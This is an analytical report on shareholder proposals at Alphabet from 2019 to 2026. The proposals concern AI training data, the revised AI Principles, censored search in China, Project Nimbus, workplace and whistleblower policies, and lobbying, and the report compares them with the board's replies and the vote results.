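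The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) argued its case at greater length in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2025), a filing that urges shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for their proxies. It noted that Google's Street View cars had captured fragments of emails and passwords from private Wi-Fi networks, and cited privacy settlements of $391.5 million with a group of US states and $1.375 billion with Texas. NLPC argued that consumers increasingly favour companies that protect their data, so openness could give Alphabet an advantage over its rivals. It also warned that the government could use Alphabet's data and models for surveillance.

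The old privacy cases give shareholders a reason to distrust Google, but they show little about how it obtains training data. NLPC addresses this more directly when it says Google trains Gemini on material from its own services, such as YouTube uploads, that people supplied for other purposes.

The board mainly replies that Alphabet keeps an "auditable system of record" for all its AI assets, including models, applications and the workflows that produce them. The record tracks where data came from and how the company used it. This reply is more specific than most of the board's, and it is relevant to the request because a company needs to know where its data came from to judge whether it used the data properly.

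However, a record of where data came from does not establish a right to use it. The board did not say who has audited the record or what they found. It pointed out that website publishers can opt out of AI training, but mentioned no equivalent for people who upload videos to YouTube. It did not mention copyright. NLPC wanted the report to include an assessment of risk, the steps Alphabet takes and measures of effectiveness, but the board described only the steps.

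Most of the 2026 reply repeats the one in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), but the company softened several assurances.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and accountability in AI development | "ensuring" | "enhancing" |
| Data governance and the company's ethical and legal standards | "to ensure compliance with" | "in line with" |
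| Work that conforms to Google's AI security framework | "All of our AI work" | "Our AI work" |
| Long-term compliance | "ensure" | "facilitate" |

The edits gave shareholders who asked the same question twice a weaker assurance the second time. Companies often make such edits to avoid promising a result, and these do not show that Google's practice changed.

Support barely changed, from 12.31% to 12.21%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal has enough support to return in 2027, but 12.21% is below the 15% needed after a second vote, so Alphabet may leave it off the ballot. Alphabet could also leave out Proposal 13 if the 2024 proposal on AI misinformation counts as the same subject.

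### The AI Principles before and after February 2025

In many of these replies the board cites Google's AI Principles. Google published them in June 2018, after employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. The document contained goals for AI and a list of applications that Google would not pursue. The list ruled out four things:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
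- weapons
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The shareholders who filed the 2020 proposal on takedown requests quoted three of those pledges and argued that Google's conduct contradicted its principles. They overstated the pledge on surveillance by leaving out the words that limited it to surveillance that breaches international norms.

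In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. In the 2025 proxy statement, the board instead says that Google uses "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align AI with several aims, including "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". That phrase is now a goal, though in 2018 Google had used it to limit what it would build. A weapons contract would have been clear evidence that Google had broken its earlier pledge, but it is much harder to prove that a company's oversight was not "appropriate".

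Alphabet sent shareholders its 2025 statement less than three months after Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Replying to a proposal about political and religious bias in generative AI, the board referred to "our recently updated long-standing AI Principles" but did not say what Google had updated. The change mattered more to a proposal about human rights in conflict zones, but in that reply the board described the new commitments without mentioning the dropped bans.

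The board's 2026 replies do not mention the revision. In answer to Proposal 13, the board wrote, "We first published our AI Principles in 2018 and they continue to guide" the company's vision of AI. This is defensible if read literally, since Google did publish principles in 2018 and still has a document with that name, but a shareholder would reasonably conclude that the 2018 commitments remained in force. The omission weakens the board's use of the principles as proof of a steady commitment, though not its case against Proposal 13 in particular, because the deleted list had little to do with misinformation.

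### The conservative proposals

Several conservative groups have accused Google of filtering too much content. In 2025 Inspire Investing, a Christian investment firm, asked for a report on how the board oversees the risk that generative AI discriminates against religious or political views. Inspire argued that vague rules against "misinformation" and "hate speech" let companies censor legitimate opinion. It cited pictures from Gemini's image generator that showed founding fathers and Nazis as Black. The board answered that Google designs its AI for all users "regardless of their viewpoints", and pointed to its model cards. It described tests for bias in how models represent groups of people, but cited none for political or religious bias.

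In 2026 the National Center for Public Policy Research asked for an independent committee to report on the risks of "an apparent lack of viewpoint diversity" among directors and senior leaders. It mainly cited political donations by Alphabet's leadership, about $7.8 million to Democratic causes and $0.4 million to Republican ones. The board replied that it already selects directors with varied backgrounds, and that auditing employees' political activities could discourage open debate. The second point is a fair concern about where such a report might lead, but the proponent had asked about leadership, not employees in general.

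Bowyer Research, acting for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked for a report on the risks of using "diagnostic tools created by politicized corporate partners". The proposal was aimed at the Southern Poverty Law Center, which publishes a list of hate groups that includes some conservative and Christian organisations. The board answered this claim more directly than most, saying that the center is not in YouTube's Priority Flagger programme and that outside groups neither set YouTube's policies nor decide what it removes. It did not say whether the center had taken part in the past, as the 2018 news reports cited by Bowyer had alleged.

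Inspire returned in 2026 with a request about water, which Google uses to cool the data centres that run its AI. It asked how Google's water policies serve long-term shareholder value, and how exposed the company is financially to shortages. The board replied that Google already publishes water use by data centre and that 72% of its freshwater withdrawals in 2024 came from sources at low risk of depletion, but it did not estimate what the risk to the other 28% could cost.

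| Meeting | Proponent | Subject | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Inspire Investing | Bias in generative AI | 0.46% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | National Center for Public Policy Research | Viewpoint diversity | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | Bowyer Research for the Heritage Foundation | Content moderation | 0.21% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | Inspire Investing | Water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |
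| 2026 | NLPC | Use of data in AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |

The 2025 figure for bias comes from PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*. NLPC is also a conservative group, but its proposal won far more support than the rest. The board says it considers a proponent's "identity and objectives" when evaluating a proposal, but outside investors seem to have cared more about the request. An investor could want to know where Google gets its training data without sharing NLPC's suspicion of government, but the proposals on viewpoint diversity and content moderation made sense only to someone who already believed that Google was politically biased.

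The water proposal's failure is harder to explain, since many investors care about water. But Inspire criticised "activist-dictated frameworks" and asked the company to leave out "non-fiduciary metrics", so an investor with environmental concerns would have gained little from the report.

Complaints about false statements by AI come from more than one political side. Both Vancity and the National Center for Public Policy Research cited a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who says that Google's AI spread lies about him. Vancity used the lawsuit to argue that the models are unreliable, while the National Center used it to argue that political uniformity among Alphabet's leaders invites litigation. Vancity's proposal won about 60 times as many votes as the National Center's.

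## What have shareholders asked about human rights, workers and lobbying?

A Google employee presented the shareholder proposal on China at Alphabet's 2019 meeting, according to Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting to Stop Google Censorship*. Abril (2019) reported in *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting* that other employees questioned executives at the same meeting about sexual harassment and employment practices. Many of the human rights and workplace proposals of the next three years grew out of objections from Google's own staff.

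### Search in China

In August 2018 *The Intercept* reported that Google was developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block material on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search site in 2010. In Proposal 14 of Alphabet's 2019 statement, unnamed shareholders asked Google to publish a human rights impact assessment of censored search in China by the end of October.

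The proponents worried about surveillance as well as censorship, because Dragonfly could have tied searches to users' phone numbers. They also cited former employees who said senior managers had kept the security and privacy teams out of key meetings about the project.

In an unusually direct reply, the board said that Google had no plans to launch Search in China, that nobody was working on such a project and that the team had moved to other work. It promised "proper human rights due diligence" before Google launched any new search product.

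The proponents doubted that the work had fully stopped and wanted the assessment done during development. If managers did sideline the privacy reviewers, a check shortly before launch would come after most of the important decisions. The company also kept open the possibility of returning to China. It said at the meeting that it continually assessed where it did business so it could offer its services as broadly as possible, according to CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company*. The proposal failed, as did the other 12.

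### Data centres and government customers

By 2020 shareholders were also asking about the governments that buy Google's technology. Those who proposed putting a human rights expert on the board cited a petition in which nearly 1,500 employees asked Google not to supply US border and immigration agencies with infrastructure, funding or engineering. The proposal received 9.0% of the vote.

In Proposal 13 of Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), the campaign group SumOfUs asked for a report on Google's decisions to put cloud data centres in "countries of significant human rights concern", and on how the company would limit the harm. It named planned sites in Indonesia, Qatar, India and Saudi Arabia. It was most worried about Saudi Arabia, because the Saudi authorities had reportedly recruited Twitter employees to spy on dissidents, and a data centre in the country could give the government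 another way to reach private data.

Google had told human rights activists that it had commissioned an independent assessment of the Saudi project and acted on the findings, but it had published neither the assessment nor a list of what it changed. SumOfUs complained that shareholders couldn't read the assessment. The board cited the assessment as part of its existing disclosure, which was a poor answer to that complaint.

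Google had been more open about its Celebrity Recognition tool. In 2020 the board told shareholders that Google had commissioned a human rights assessment of the tool, used it to set the tool's limits, and published a summary. The board did not cite the greater security concerns that a data centre raises as a reason for withholding a summary of the Saudi findings.

The board also assured SumOfUs that the Audit Committee's charter specifically covered human rights. Proponents say Alphabet removed that wording in October 2025. In another 2022 proposal, shareholders asked about Google's policies on military and "militarized policing" agencies. The board replied that the company already disclosed its principles for government work. At the time, those principles included pledges on weapons and surveillance that Google dropped in 2025.

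In 2024 shareholders rejected a proposal for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising policies, according to Futu. Targeted advertising returned to the ballot in 2025 as Proposal 12. Google's systems help determine who sees an advertisement, so an assessment could examine Google's own choices, whereas with cloud services the customer makes many of the important choices.

### Project Nimbus and the 2026 proposal on user data

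Proposal 11 of 2026 was about those customers. Zevin Asset Management, an investment firm, filed it for two shareholders, Denise and Gerald Bergman, with several co-filers. The filers asked the board to report on the risks from gaps in Alphabet's control of customer and user data, including how those gaps could lead Google's products and cloud services to assist "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments that overreach.

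The proponents' main example was Project Nimbus, under which Google provides cloud services to the Israeli government. Google's acceptable use policy forbids customers from violating other people's legal rights or using its cloud in ways that can cause death or serious injury. Citing *The Guardian*, the proponents said Google had accepted contract terms that limit its ability to restrict how the government uses the service. If so, Google may be unable to enforce its policy against the Israeli government.

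The rest of their evidence was less relevant. They cited a €50 million French privacy fine, a lawsuit over Chrome's "incognito" mode and a $425 million jury verdict over tracking that continued after users had switched it off. These cases give shareholders a reason to doubt Google's privacy controls, but they concern data that Google collected for itself and are not evidence of how governments use Google Cloud.

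The board replied that Alphabet's safeguards and published reports already dealt with the proponents' concerns. The table compares the main safeguards and reports with the case the proponents had in mind, where the government is the customer.

| What the board cited | What it covers | What it misses when a government is the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Google Transparency Report | Governments' requests for user data and for removal of content | A government analysing data in its own account has no need to send Google a request |
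| Google's status as a "data processor" | Google may not use customers' data for its own purposes, such as advertising | The customer's own purposes |
| Independent certifications | Security, privacy and compliance controls | Whether the customer uses a secure system to harm people |
| Customers' own impact assessments | Data protection risks, as the customer judges them | An independent judgement of the customer |
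| Ban on sensitive categories in personalised advertising | Advertisers' use of race, religion or sexual orientation | Profiling by police or armed forces |

The safeguards protect a customer's data from Google, hackers and governments that demand access to it. But they do little to protect people whose data a government has already gathered and is analysing on Google's servers. Strong confidentiality can even make misuse of that data harder for Google to detect.

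The board came closest to addressing the request when it said that a "risk council" oversees Google Cloud's data governance. But it did not say whether the council reviews individual government contracts or has ever refused one. It also did not say how often Google has suspended a government for breaking the acceptable use policy, which would have helped shareholders judge whether the policy constrains anyone.

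Alphabet's reply did not mention Nimbus or Israel. It may have had good reasons, since government contracts are often confidential and a cloud provider that inspected its customers' work would soon lose them. But the proponents had let the company omit proprietary information, and Alphabet could have said in general terms which contract terms Google will not accept, without describing any one customer.

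Proposal 11 received 6.01% of the vote, or about 18.5% of outside votes on the usual assumption. The 6.01% exceeds the 5% a proposal needs to return after a first vote. But in 2022 a shareholder, Brandon Hardy, proposed a report on data collection, privacy and security. If that counts as the same subject, Proposal 11 needed 15%, and Alphabet could leave a similar proposal off the 2027 ballot.

### After the walkout

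In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. *The New York Times* had reported that Google paid millions of dollars to executives who left after accusations of misconduct. Four proposals on the 2019 ballot drew on the protest or on its demands:

- **Employment practices.** Proposal 5 asked Alphabet to renounce forced arbitration, which obliges employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It also covered non-compete agreements, agreements not to recruit other companies' staff, and secrecy clauses that employees had to accept when settling harassment claims.
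- **Harassment.** Proposal 7 asked for a review of harassment policies and a report, which might include the number of dismissals and settlements. Its proponents accused executives of hypocrisy for supporting progressive causes, and also wanted more political and religious diversity in hiring.
- **An employee director.** Proposal 11 asked the board to nominate an employee who was not an executive. The protesters had made the same demand.
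- **Clawbacks.** Proposal 15, the clawback request, was aimed at executives whose misconduct, or failure to manage others' misconduct, seriously harmed the company.

The board could point to real changes that Google had made before the shareholders voted. In November 2018 Google announced a single site for reporting complaints, more support for complainants and more detail in its internal report on investigations. In February 2019 it said it would no longer require current or future employees to arbitrate employment disputes. The board said the review behind the new harassment policies was a response to employees' concerns, so the walkout clearly had more influence than the shareholder vote.

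The board opposed the proposal for an employee director, saying that it valued experience of running large organisations and that staff could already question leaders at company-wide meetings. But asking questions at a meeting doesn't give an employee a vote on the board or access to its papers. After the proposal failed, one Google employee complained that executives "feign powerlessness as if we're not a company the size of some countries", according to The Gazette (2019). Shareholders asked for an employee director again in 2022, and the board again opposed the request.

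Google ended forced arbitration, but the change did not cover everyone who worked for Alphabet. In 2020 shareholders asked how many people elsewhere in the group, including contract workers, still had to arbitrate. The board answered that several of Alphabet's smaller companies had followed Google and the group had removed the requirement from its direct agreements with contract workers. The group had also encouraged outside suppliers to consider doing the same, but could not compel them. The board did not say how many people were still bound.

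The arbitration proposal won 16.1% of the vote and one on whistleblowers won 4.9%, according to the totals Alphabet reported. The usual formula for estimating outside support doesn't work for 2020, but the vote on equal voting rights can be used to set an upper limit. The equal voting proposal won about 200 million votes, before the stock split. If none came from Class B holders, outside shareholders cast at least 200 million votes, so at most about 51% of outside votes supported the arbitration proposal and 15.5% the whistleblower proposal.

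In 2020 Alphabet settled shareholder lawsuits over its workplace culture and, according to the investment firm Whistle Stop Capital, agreed to limit secrecy in harassment and discrimination cases. That September the company promised that employees who settled sexual harassment claims could still disclose the facts. It also promised to review workplace policy at every Alphabet company each year. In its 2022 reply to Whistle Stop, the board listed the September commitments but did not mention the settlement.

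### Whistleblowers and AI ethics staff

Most of the workplace proposals had nothing to do with AI. The table shows where their supporting statements mentioned it.

| Year | Request | AI in the supporting statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | End forced arbitration and similar practices | None |
| 2019 | Report on harassment policies | None |
| 2019 | Nominate an employee director | Petition and resignations over Project Maven |
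| 2020 | Report on forced arbitration | None |
| 2020 | Report on whistleblower policies | Project Maven, and advice from the research institute AI Now |
| 2021 | Outside review of whistleblower policies | The dismissal of Timnit Gebru |
| 2022 | Report on secrecy clauses | None |

The 2020 whistleblower proposal is the most interesting for AI governance because it could have protected people who raised concerns about lawful conduct. Alphabet's policy protected people who reported violations of law, company policy or its code of conduct, including its human rights commitments. The proponents asked the board to consider also covering information "concerning the public interest". An engineer who believed that a lawful AI product was dangerous might have no violation to report under the existing policy, but could be protected under the wider one. The board replied that its policies were already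 "broad in scope" and did not discuss the extension.

In December 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team and was researching the risks of technology, including Google's own. Thousands of employees signed a letter that called the dismissal a danger to people working for "ethical and just AI". The proponents of Proposal 8 in Alphabet's *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021) cited this and a complaint in which the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, accused Google of illegally dismissing and monitoring employees who were organising. They asked for an outside review of how well the whistleblower policies protected human rights and a public report on it.

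The board said it disagreed with "a number of the claims and characterizations" but did not say which, and it did not mention Gebru. It listed improvements such as faster investigations, follow-up meetings for people who had complained of harassment, discrimination or retaliation, and reports to the board on how well its programmes worked.

These steps could help someone who reports a manager for harassment. They do not address a researcher's freedom to publish findings that embarrass the company, or what happens when a researcher and an executive disagree about a product's risks. The proponents are partly responsible for that gap, because they asked about whistleblowing in general and used Gebru as one example among several. An outside review might have examined Gebru's case, but the request did not require it.

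The 2022 proposal on secrecy clauses had a similar limit. Whistle Stop asked about agreements that stop workers from discussing unlawful acts, including harassment and discrimination. The board quoted contract terms that let employees discuss their working conditions and disclose the facts behind harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims, but none that would let a departing researcher discuss the safety of an AI model.

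In a 2026 proposal about hiring, the SOC Investment Group argued that US immigration policy threatened Alphabet's supply of AI talent. It noted that six of the eight people who wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper behind today's generative AI, were born abroad.

### Lobbying and political spending

Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 ballot had a proposal on lobbying. Shareholders raised the subject in a 2021 antitrust proposal, asking how the board oversaw the risks of anticompetitive practices and what part it played in Alphabet's related "public policy activities". The board described how its committee monitored competition law, but not how directors supervised the company's efforts to influence that law. The proponents of another 2021 proposal asked for a list of charitable donations above $5,000, mainly because they feared controversy over gifts made after the racial justice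 protests of 2020. The board pointed to information Google already published on its main charitable programmes.

In 2022, the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management made the first broad request for lobbying disclosure among these proposals. It asked for an annual report on Alphabet's lobbying policies, each payment and its recipient, and how managers and directors approved the payments. The report would also cover indirect lobbying, in which a trade association lobbies with its members' money.

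Much of the direct spending was already public. Boston Common calculated that Alphabet had spent about $94 million on federal lobbying from 2015 to 2020, or nearly $16 million a year. Alphabet had also spent €5.75 million in Europe in 2020, more than any other company. Spending through other organisations was harder to trace, because Alphabet listed 378 trade associations, advocacy groups and other nonprofits that it supported, but not how much it paid each one or how much of the money went to lobbying.

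The board said Google's public policy website already contained "much of the information" requested. The site had the company's policies, links to its lobbying filings and a list of the groups that received the most substantial support. The board also said that the CPA-Zicklin Index, a ranking of companies' political disclosure, had put Alphabet in its top category three years running. But that index covers spending on elections, so a high score is weak evidence of openness about lobbying payments. The board did not explain why the company would name the groups but not the amounts it gave them.

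Those payments matter because a trade association may oppose what its member publicly supports. In a separate 2022 proposal, Zevin asked whether lobbying by Alphabet and its associations was consistent with the Paris climate agreement. The board gave examples of climate laws that Google had supported directly, and said it encouraged associations to adopt sensible climate policies. It added that membership did not mean endorsing an association's whole agenda. That is reasonable, but it means shareholders cannot tell from Google's own positions what its membership fees pay for.

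Shareholders rejected both lobbying proposals. In 2024, they rejected another lobbying proposal and one on political and charitable giving.

The 2022 argument over lobbying did not include AI policy. Boston Common's examples of conflicts between Alphabet and the groups it funded concerned climate, voting rights and school mask rules, while Zevin's proposal was only about climate. Even a full list of payments would not have shown which AI laws those groups supported or opposed. Zevin's approach could have been adapted to show this by comparing the lobbying with Google's AI Principles.

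In 2026 AI policy came up in two proposals on other subjects. One asked for the Audit Committee to oversee AI, including "public policy and regulatory risks pertaining to AI", which would cover the effect of new laws on Alphabet more clearly than Alphabet's efforts to shape them. The other, from the SOC Investment Group, cited a 2024 letter in which Google told the US Department of Labor that immigration rules were limiting its ability to hire AI specialists. SOC used the letter to support its own case and did not complain about the lobbying.
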